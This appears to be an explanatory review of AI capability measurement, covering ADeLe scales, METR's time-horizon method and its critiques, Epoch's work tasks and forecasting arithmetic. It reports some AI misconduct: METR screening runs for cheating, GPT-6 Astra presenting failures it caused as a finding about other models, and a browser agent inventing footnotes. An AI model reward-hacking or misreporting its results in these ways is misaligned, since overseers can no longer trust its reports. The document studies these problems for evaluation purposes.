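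The shortage matters because strong models often succeed at level 5, so their curves cross 50% beyond the data. To fit the curves there, Zhou and colleagues assume that every system's success rate falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption as much weight as all the measured levels combined. An ability of 7 therefore depends heavily on an assumption about tasks that nobody has written. The same answers would have given a different ability if they had put the zero at level 12 or 30.

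*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* extends the analysis to 21 models and combines the 18 scales into ten groups. In every group, at least one model exceeds level 5, and progress over time looks close to linear in nearly all of them. Abilities have risen, but the pace at the highest levels is uncertain because those levels are extrapolated. The analysis includes no Claude models, and it is not an independent replication because it uses scores from ADeLe's researchers.

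The ADeLe Team acknowledges that models and agents much more powerful than the original 15 models have appeared since it released the first version in March 2025, and it has asked other researchers to help build the next version. Evaluators could add new items at levels 6 and above to the existing scales without discarding the old ones. The levels of weaker systems should hardly change, because those systems would fail nearly all of the new items. Extending the scales depends on finding people who can write such items.

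A regulator would have further reason to wait for a newer version, because the rubrics don't specifically cover dangerous skills and a profile based on old or easy items could badly underestimate a new system. Still, the approach suits thresholds better than an index score does, because a rule could refer to a described level of a particular ability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has also published scales with described levels, but its experts assign the levels by judgment. The ADeLe Team considers test results a sounder basis, but accepts that the OECD's simpler approach is useful to policymakers.

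### Agents and behavioural tendencies

All of ADeLe's items are text questions with a definite answer, and the models answered them without tools. Many of today's systems work as agents, so a profile of the model alone may poorly describe what people use. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which applies demand ratings to jobs, acknowledges this limitation. Its example is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. A model may lack it, but software that tracks unseen objects can supply it. Good tools can also lower a task's demands, for instance by listing the available actions so that the model doesn't have to work them out.

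*Agent psychometrics* (2026) deals with scaffolds directly. It predicts whether coding agents will complete particular tasks, and treats an agent's ability as a sum:

$$\theta_{\text{agent}} = \theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}}$$

If this holds, an evaluator who has tested a model in one scaffold, and has tested a second scaffold with other models, can estimate how the first model would do in the second scaffold. But the formula can't represent a scaffold that helps one model and hinders another, and the method leaves out agents that combine several models. Its forecasts are more accurate when they use the code, the tests and a known solution as well as the description of the problem. Someone with a new bug to fix has the code but no solution yet, so they would have less information to forecast from.

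Demand ratings can also help evaluators study what a system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure behavioural tendencies as well as capabilities, and uses ADeLe's ratings as one of its tools for predicting errors before a model answers. Tendencies are harder to put on such a scale because a higher level is not always better. More logical ability is never a disadvantage on a logic problem, but a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless.

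## Measuring difficulty by the time people need

ADeLe rates the difficulty of a task on 18 scales. METR's time horizon uses a single familiar quantity, the time a skilled person takes to do the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure to express AI capabilities in human terms, because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant in practice.

ADeLe rates the time a task takes separately from the skill it requires. METR's method works only if time predicts which tasks AI systems fail, even if time doesn't explain why a task is difficult.

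### Timing people

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* breaks down the 170 tasks in the first version. Sixty-six were single steps that take people between one and 30 seconds, 97 came from a set of longer tasks called HCAST, and seven were research problems that take at least eight hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), gives two examples of long tasks. Rewriting a Python tool that tests trades on past data to run faster on a graphics processor takes people about eight hours. Correcting the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip takes about 30 hours.

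METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no valid times, often because too few people succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian report in their statistical study of the time horizon that METR used estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in the second version, 1.1.

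None of these people know the project beforehand. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and acknowledges that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in their normal job. The overstatement can be large. Witkin points out that when METR gave contractors issues from its own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, within limits on time and on how much text it can process. METR chooses the agent's scaffold beforehand, using a separate set of practice tasks. Afterwards, language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have earned points by cheating, and several people review those runs.

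### The 50% and 80% horizons

METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. If $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how able the system is, and $\beta$, the slope, sets how fast its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The chance is 50% where the right-hand side equals zero, which gives a 50% horizon of $h = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Substituting $h$ gives a more convenient form:

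$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\beta\log_2(t/h)}}$$

For a system with an 8-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a 1-hour task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.8 and the chance of success is 86%. A 64-hour task is three doublings longer than the horizon, and the chance of success is 14%.

| Time people need | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
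| 1 hour | 86% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by the slope of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.3 doublings below 8 hours, at about 1.6 hours. This system's 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

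The 80% figure is less informative than it looks because a curve with only two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limits. Suppose a new system improves only on very long tasks. The best-fitting curve may then be flatter, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.4. Its 80% horizon would be 0.9 hours, down from 1.6, even though the system got no worse at anything. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

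### Reading an eight-hour horizon

A horizon of eight hours describes how difficult a task is, not how long the system can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't mean that the system can do half of all eight-hour jobs, or any particular share of them, because the test tasks cover only a few kinds of technical work. A long task has to be a single connected piece of work, so a set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still counts as a one-hour task.

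The 50% success rate is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian's study found the same pattern across 26 systems. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that a logistic curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. The time people need for a task therefore leaves out much of what determines whether a system can do it.

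### The ceiling

To find the point where a system succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the system mostly fails and tasks that it mostly solves. Version 1.1, from January 2026, was meant to add more tasks that systems mostly fail. It raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 had measured human times (METR, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, already describes the larger suite as "nearly saturated".

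Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 tasks in the suite with estimated times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

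A rough calculation shows why so few tasks give such an uncertain estimate. If a test had 19 tasks of 16 hours each and systems had a slope of 0.6, a system with a 5.3-hour horizon would solve about five tasks on average, one with a 12-hour horizon about eight, and one with a 66-hour horizon about 15. The margin of error is about four tasks either way, so luck could easily make a 12-hour system look several times better or worse. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

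Choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, which may be why Becker's figure is higher than 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

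Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and four would cost at least $32,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to give up a month. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating how long people would need from how well AI models do, based on the relationship between the two on tasks where both are known. This could save a lot of money on new tasks similar in length to those already timed, but for much longer tasks it has to assume that the same relationship holds.

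Cotra also questions whether the time one person needs is the right measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among ten people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces that different people can do. If all big projects could be divided cleanly, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, and its time horizon wouldn't mean much. Cotra thinks this is probably not quite true, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would give a low difficulty to work that is large but easy to divide.

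### The update of November 2026

METR released a new version of the suite on 20 November 2026, adding more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. The doubling time of about 3.6 months means tenfold growth each year. In 2025, METR reported a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years, or a little more than threefold growth each year.

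These results come mostly from work that a computer can check. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says it is an open question how far such progress carries over to work where success is harder to define. Developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. That is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction, so there is reason to expect less progress on such work.

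METR therefore included tasks from AI research that call for judgment. One of these produced the evaluation designs that its staff rejected. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

The judgment tasks are useful evidence of a weakness, but they don't extend the time-horizon chart, because someone has to decide whether an evaluation design is useful, and another group with different needs might decide differently. Kinniment and colleagues mention the growing difficulty of measurement in the title of the update. Evaluators can keep using automatically scored tasks, but these have to become so long that timing people on them is impractical. Switching to judgment tasks would lose the inexpensive,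 repeatable scoring that the method relies on.

### Human time and AI difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's study, from October 2026, tested this on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 systems, which predate the new suite. It replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve $f$ that can bend but never fall:

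$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

If METR's assumption were right, $f$ would be a straight line. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This means the suite's 30-minute tasks are, on average, barely harder for an AI system than the 2-minute ones. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold and METR's chart shows them as equal steps.

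The study checked that this bend was real by fitting the curves to about four-fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicting results on the rest. The flexible curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

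One possible reason for the flat stretch is that the human times for short tasks are very noisy. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If one task takes longer than another mainly because its instructions are longer, the extra time is only weak evidence that the task is harder for a machine.

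The finding matters in practice for tasks longer than those in the data. Nguyen and Fithian warn that these tasks could have another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one. A flat stretch would make the horizon shoot up after a small improvement in ability, and METR's straight-line formula could not reveal this. Nobody yet knows whether the tasks in the November suite behave this way. To find out, an evaluator would need many tasks of several days each, with human times accurate enough to distinguish a two-day task from a four-day one.

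The same study also estimated each system's ability, $\alpha$, without converting it into minutes. Once the researchers had chosen suitable units, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than the study's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these software tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

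Human time may be a less useful measure of difficulty in other domains. When METR tried the method on video understanding, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether AI systems succeeded. Another study in 2026 also found a weak relationship across a wide range of economically useful tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's study suggests that robotics may need a different measure of difficulty.

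### Levels and doubling times

METR treats the human time for each task as if it were exact, although it often comes from three or four people. Witkin objected that METR's confidence intervals ignore this uncertainty, and expected the true intervals to be enormous. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, has since carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and also tried several other changes:

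| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | All horizons higher or lower by a factor of 2.3 |
| Take account of failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% higher |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The first row shows that Witkin was too pessimistic about random error, which largely cancels out over many tasks. But the second row supports his view that the horizons themselves are uncertain. An estimate of 12 hours could mean anything from 5 to 28 hours, even before counting the ordinary confidence interval. The third row corrects for a bias opposite to the one he emphasised. People who failed a task would presumably have needed longer to finish it, so averaging only the successful attempts makes the task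 look quicker than it is.

The doubling time holds up because a constant error has no effect on it. If METR overstates every human time by a factor of $k$, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and

$$\log_2(kh) = \log_2 k + \log_2 h$$

so the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up without becoming steeper. Only an error that changes along the scale can alter the growth rate. Suppose METR's data show the horizon rising from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If the longest tasks would really take a suitable expert half as long, while the one-hour tasks are correct, there were only three doublings and each took more than five months.

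Witkin suspects an error of this kind, because a specialist has more time to save on a long task than on a short one. ErnestScribbler suggests there could be an error in the other direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the real growth is faster than the chart shows. METR hasn't published the data that would settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

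The reanalysis also leaves out errors on the AI side. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST set have public solutions, which newer systems may have seen more often in training. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's first version and found that 21 had either public solutions or public questions. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most at the time, a few hours, and that developers could easily train for many of the topics, such as cybersecurity contests. Such training would raise the horizons of later systems more than those of earlier ones, making progress look faster than it was. The larger suites reduce the influence of any one topic but don't rule out the problem.

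Even if a doubling time is accurate for the past, it may not hold in the future. Moss fitted four statistical models to the data from version 1.1, and they described the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Tidy tasks

The best-known objection to the time horizon is that its tasks are unrealistically tidy. The standard tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and come with a program that scores the answer. METR's 2025 paper lists other differences from real work:

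- The system doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks require it to make careful use of a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the result.
- The surroundings usually stay the same unless the system changes them.

In the paper, METR also rated every task of a minute or longer on 16 such "messiness" factors. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, since those tasks are the most like real work. This is a fair criticism of how METR presented its findings in 2025, but the models it tested are now far behind the leading ones. The low success rate could also partly reflect task length, if the messier tasks tended to be longer.

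METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and warns that a system with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job. It mainly defends the trend, and its 2025 paper argues that even if all the measured horizons were ten times too long, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that can do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so it would delay any given level by less than two years if horizons double every seven months, and by one year if they double every 3.6 months.

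This defence is sound as long as the gap between tidy and messy work stays about the same size. If systems are improving faster on tasks that a computer can score, the gap is growing, and the delay grows with it. METR has some evidence on each side. It found similar exponential trends in several other fields, although the horizons were longer or shorter. But when people judged the overall quality of an agent's work, they found it substantially worse than the automatic scores had suggested. The judgment tasks in the November update are a step towards measuring the gap, but one round of results can't show whether it is growing.

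For anyone outside software, the differences between fields matter more than the exact horizon on the chart. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A system with a horizon of a week on METR's software tasks might have a horizon of only a few minutes on another kind of work, and an employer can't know its horizon there without testing it on that work.

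## Comparing test results with performance at real work

Most employers would rather look up a published score than spend weeks testing a system on their own work. Whether the score can replace that testing depends on its predictive validity, the degree to which it predicts performance outside the test. Psychologists check the predictive validity of hiring tests by comparing applicants' scores with their later job performance.

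To do the equivalent for AI, an evaluator takes several systems with known test scores, gives them work that somebody needs done, has qualified people judge the results, and checks whether the systems with higher scores did better work. Ideally, the judges don't know who or what produced each result, and some of the results come from people, because failing to meet a standard is a poor reason to reject a system if experienced staff also fail to meet it.

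The answer depends heavily on which systems take part. Across several generations of systems, almost any test will predict performance at work, and so will the release date. A buyer has to choose among the current leaders, whose scores are close together. Suppose the correlation between scores and quality of work is $r$ across all systems, and the leaders' scores vary only a fraction $u$ as much as everyone's. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among the leaders is

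$$r_{\text{leaders}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.2$, the correlation falls to 0.38. The same test could therefore track five years of progress very well but be little help in comparing this month's models.

### Epoch's own tasks

Epoch has come close to such a check by trying to hand its own work to AI. Mantell and Stewart describe the first round, in October 2026, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each got about as much context as a new hire, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing what it expects of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

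Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric on average, but Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met the easier items, so 65% doesn't necessarily mean 65% of the way to automation. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was testing so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, a mistake that could make an experiment worthless even if it met most of a rubric.

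In the November round, Hong again found that no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

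A model can meet 82% of items on average and still fail every task, because a task passes only when nearly all its items are met. If a task has 20 items and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it meets all 20 about 2% of the time. It would need to meet each item about 97% of the time to have an even chance of meeting all 20. Real items aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows how a model could improve a lot before taking over any task, and then take over several in quick succession.

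Epoch's choice of tasks also makes total failure more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, models will do worse on the remaining set than on Epoch's work as a whole.

### What eleven tasks can show

The October round had only 11 tasks, so a score of zero is a rough measurement. A model that could pass a fifth of all such tasks would have a 9% chance of passing none of the 11, and a score of zero is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 24%. All six models failed every task, which strengthens the conclusion for the group, but by less than 66 separate tasks would, because the models all faced the same 11.

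The 17-point gap is harder to judge because its margin of error depends on how much the difference between the two models varies from task to task. With 11 tasks, the gap is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of that difference is below about 25 points. The gap is probably real if Fable led by a similar amount on nearly every task, but it might disappear on another 11 tasks if two tasks account for most of it.

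The two rounds together give four points of comparison between the index and the work:

| System | Epoch's index | Average share of rubric met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Anthropic's newer model did better on both measures. OpenAI's newer model scored near the top of the index but did no better than its predecessor at Epoch's work. Comparisons between rounds are less reliable than those within a round, and four systems are too few to establish a correlation. Still, the results give buyers reason not to assume that models with equal index scores will do equally well at office work.

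The individual mistakes are arguably more useful than the averages. One experiment in which a leading model misread failures is enough to show that it can make that error, so a manager would know to look for it. More evidence would be needed to show how often the error happens, or how the models would do for an employer with different work and lower standards.

The same two models rank in the opposite order on a different set of professional tasks. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, built the GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The difference is about six tasks, which could easily be chance. Safety filters also lowered both models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues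 publish a second ranking without those fields. The full ranking is more useful to a biologist, since a refusal leaves the work undone, while the second is better for estimating the models' ability.

### Paid projects and requests from colleagues

The Remote Labor Index uses more projects than Epoch and covers more trades, including architecture, animation and audio. Human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's version. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main figure, the automation rate, as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average.

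The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%. Over roughly the same period, the best score on Epoch's index rose from about 150 to 162. This shared rise is only weak evidence that the index predicts the automation rate, because almost any two measures of AI capability have risen since 2025.

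OpenAI has a larger and more natural source of evidence in the tasks that its own researchers give to coding agents. In October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Success rates vary widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. A team that mostly monitors training runs would therefore see agents succeed about three times as often as a team that writes inference code.

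The tasks that researchers delegate to agents are jobs somebody wanted done, which is a great advantage over an invented test. But the success rate depends on which tasks the researchers choose to delegate. It overstates the agents' ability if researchers delegate only what they expect to work, and it understates progress if they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve.

The success figures also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains that an AI classifier judged the outcomes up to July and that the analysis left out uncertain ones. Leaving those out probably favours tasks with a clear result, which agents tend to do better. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successes also needed at least one human intervention.

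Software already has a natural standard, which is whether the people who maintain a project accept a proposed change. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. This is stricter than the hidden tests in SWE-bench because a maintainer can reject working code that is hard to read or does more than the issue required. In November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in its comparison.

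The 80.3% record on SWE-bench Pro was set on different problems from that 49.1%, and some of SWE-bench Pro's tests were faulty, so it would be wrong to blame the difference on bad code. To measure how much automatic tests miss, an evaluator would have to grade the same changes both ways and count those that pass the tests but that a maintainer would reject.

### Causes of the gap

A system that can do a job may score well on tests and still perform poorly at work. One common reason is that it lacks context, since a test item comes with everything needed to answer it, whereas an employee relies on past decisions, house style and conversations with colleagues.

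In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a version of one of his published articles, using the same data and Epoch's earlier posts. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions it was meant to cover. Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds. The model added graphs and links but introduced new errors, and Ho would rather have started from scratch. Extra context fixed some faults but not others. An evaluator can therefore distinguish missing context from missing ability by supplying the context and running the task again.

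Unclear goals cause a different kind of failure, which two tests from companies that supply AI developers illustrate. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified, well-defined accounting tasks. They scored about 37% on average, which shows that people also fall short of professional standards. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

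Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on tax work with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. One client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or was delayed. An answer key limited to Anna's question would have marked the agent right. The two tests differ in more than clarity, so comparing them doesn't measure how much unclear goals matter, but Anna's case suggests why good results on a test with clear goals might not carry over to one with unclear goals.

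Checking costs can cancel the benefit of an agent that often succeeds. Suppose that a task takes a person $T$ hours, that the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and that checking its work takes $c$ hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the agent saves

$$pT - c$$

hours on average. For a three-hour task and OpenAI's three success rates, this gives:

| Agent's success rate | Longest check that still saves time | Average saving with a 30-minute check |
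|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 46% | 1 hour 23 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes | 1 hour 52 minutes |

The formula undervalues failed attempts, because a person can often use part of one. It also assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake, which is optimistic. A system whose errors look like good work takes more effort to check than one that fails obviously, but a benchmark score doesn't distinguish between them.

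Organisations also take time to change how they work, even when they make the agents themselves. In January 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median had risen to more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and OpenAI's November report put it at $2,400. Some of that growth reflects better agents, but some probably reflects people learning what to delegate. A hospital or bank also has to consider its regulators and old software.

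When one step gets faster, another may hold up the work. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, where if a model became better than the staff at writing questions in advance, the difficult part would be asking good follow-ups during the recording. Tests of separate tasks miss such steps. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* similarly objects that GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, leaves out meetings and the slow work of building trust with clients.

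If a gap between test results and real work remains after an evaluator has supplied the context, clarified the goal and allowed for checking and delay, it is evidence of a lack of ability. Ho found a clear case when he asked ChatGPT's browser agent to move an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack. The agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes and put them in the wrong place, even though he had given it the document and a clear goal. This weakness fits a broader pattern at the time, since METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for its main software tasks. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own failed runs is also evidence of a lack of ability, because it had access to the information it needed.

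### From more code to more software

Field studies of output measure the combined effect of these causes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. An evaluator who counted lines of code would have greatly overestimated AI's effect on the software that reaches users.

A simple calculation shows that this gap doesn't require the code to be bad. If writing code makes up a share $s$ of the work behind a release and becomes $k$ times as fast, while everything else stays the same, the number of releases rises by a factor of

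$$\frac{1}{1-s+s/k}$$

A 180% increase makes $k$ equal to 2.8. If coding were 36% of the work, and design, testing, review and approval were the rest, releases would rise by 30%, as the economists found. But the same figures would also fit if much of the extra code was useless and developers threw it away. Only examining the code more closely, as FrontierCode attempts to do, could distinguish between these explanations.

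The possibility of slow adoption also weakens a popular argument against benchmarks. Ho points out that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained muted, and concludes that the benchmark is falling short as an early indicator of automation. That conclusion holds if the aim is to predict economic effects soon after a model's release. The argument is less convincing as a judgment of what the models could do, because slow adoption would produce the same muted effects even if GDPval measured professional ability perfectly.

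### Lessons from other fields

Other industries have had to relate test results to real-world performance for much longer. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw on transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals to argue that AI evaluators should choose measures that apply to real-world performance, keep refining them, and build institutions and norms to support the work. Drug regulators, for instance, keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a medicine, because a trial with a few thousand patients can miss a rare harm. An AI developer could similarly record where its systems fail in use and add those cases to the next round of tests.

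The usual objection to relying on field results is that they arrive too late. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 within weeks of Epoch's first round, and a study of software releases may take longer than a model remains in the lead. Field results also depend on prices, managers and customers, not just the model. For dangerous capabilities, evidence from use would come only after harm had occurred.

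The reply is right that field studies can't replace tests, but that is no reason to trust a test that nobody has compared with real work. Evaluators can make that comparison with older systems while they use the test on new ones. They would have to repeat it because the relationship may change, particularly if developers train for the test. Epoch could do this by running the same work tasks on every major release. If it kept the tasks that models had already learned to do, it would know after a few dozen systems whether its index predicts differences between models of the same age.

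## Using capability measurements in forecasts

To turn a series of scores into a date, a forecaster needs a defined target, a scale that stays comparable over the years, a trend, and a rule for deciding when a system has met the target. The time horizon is the easiest measure to use because it expresses both the present level and the target in hours. If the horizon doubles every $T$ months, the wait is

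$$\text{months to target} = T\,\log_2\frac{H_{\text{target}}}{H_{\text{now}}}$$

Suppose the leading systems have a time horizon of 40 hours, about the working week described in reports of METR's November 2026 update, and the target is 2,000 hours, about a working year. Reaching the target requires a fiftyfold increase, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months, until mid-2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take 40 months, until early 2030.

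An error in the starting level affects a forecast much less than an error in the doubling time, which lengthens or shortens the whole wait. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than estimated, the systems need another 1.2 doublings, which add about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower.

A forecast also needs a careful rule for deciding whether its target has been met. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year, and her median was 24 hours. The tasks METR was using at the time could reliably measure only up to 16 hours, so they could not have settled the forecast. She had foreseen that METR would need new ones. METR also doesn't report a horizon for every leading model. In May it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without one, so the longest reported horizon may be shorter than the longest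 that exists.

### Horizons that do not match the target

The formula helps only if some horizon corresponds to the target. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does.

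The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from METR's new test version and partly from cutting the required time horizon from three years to one. That threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which is nearly a year if each doubling takes seven months.

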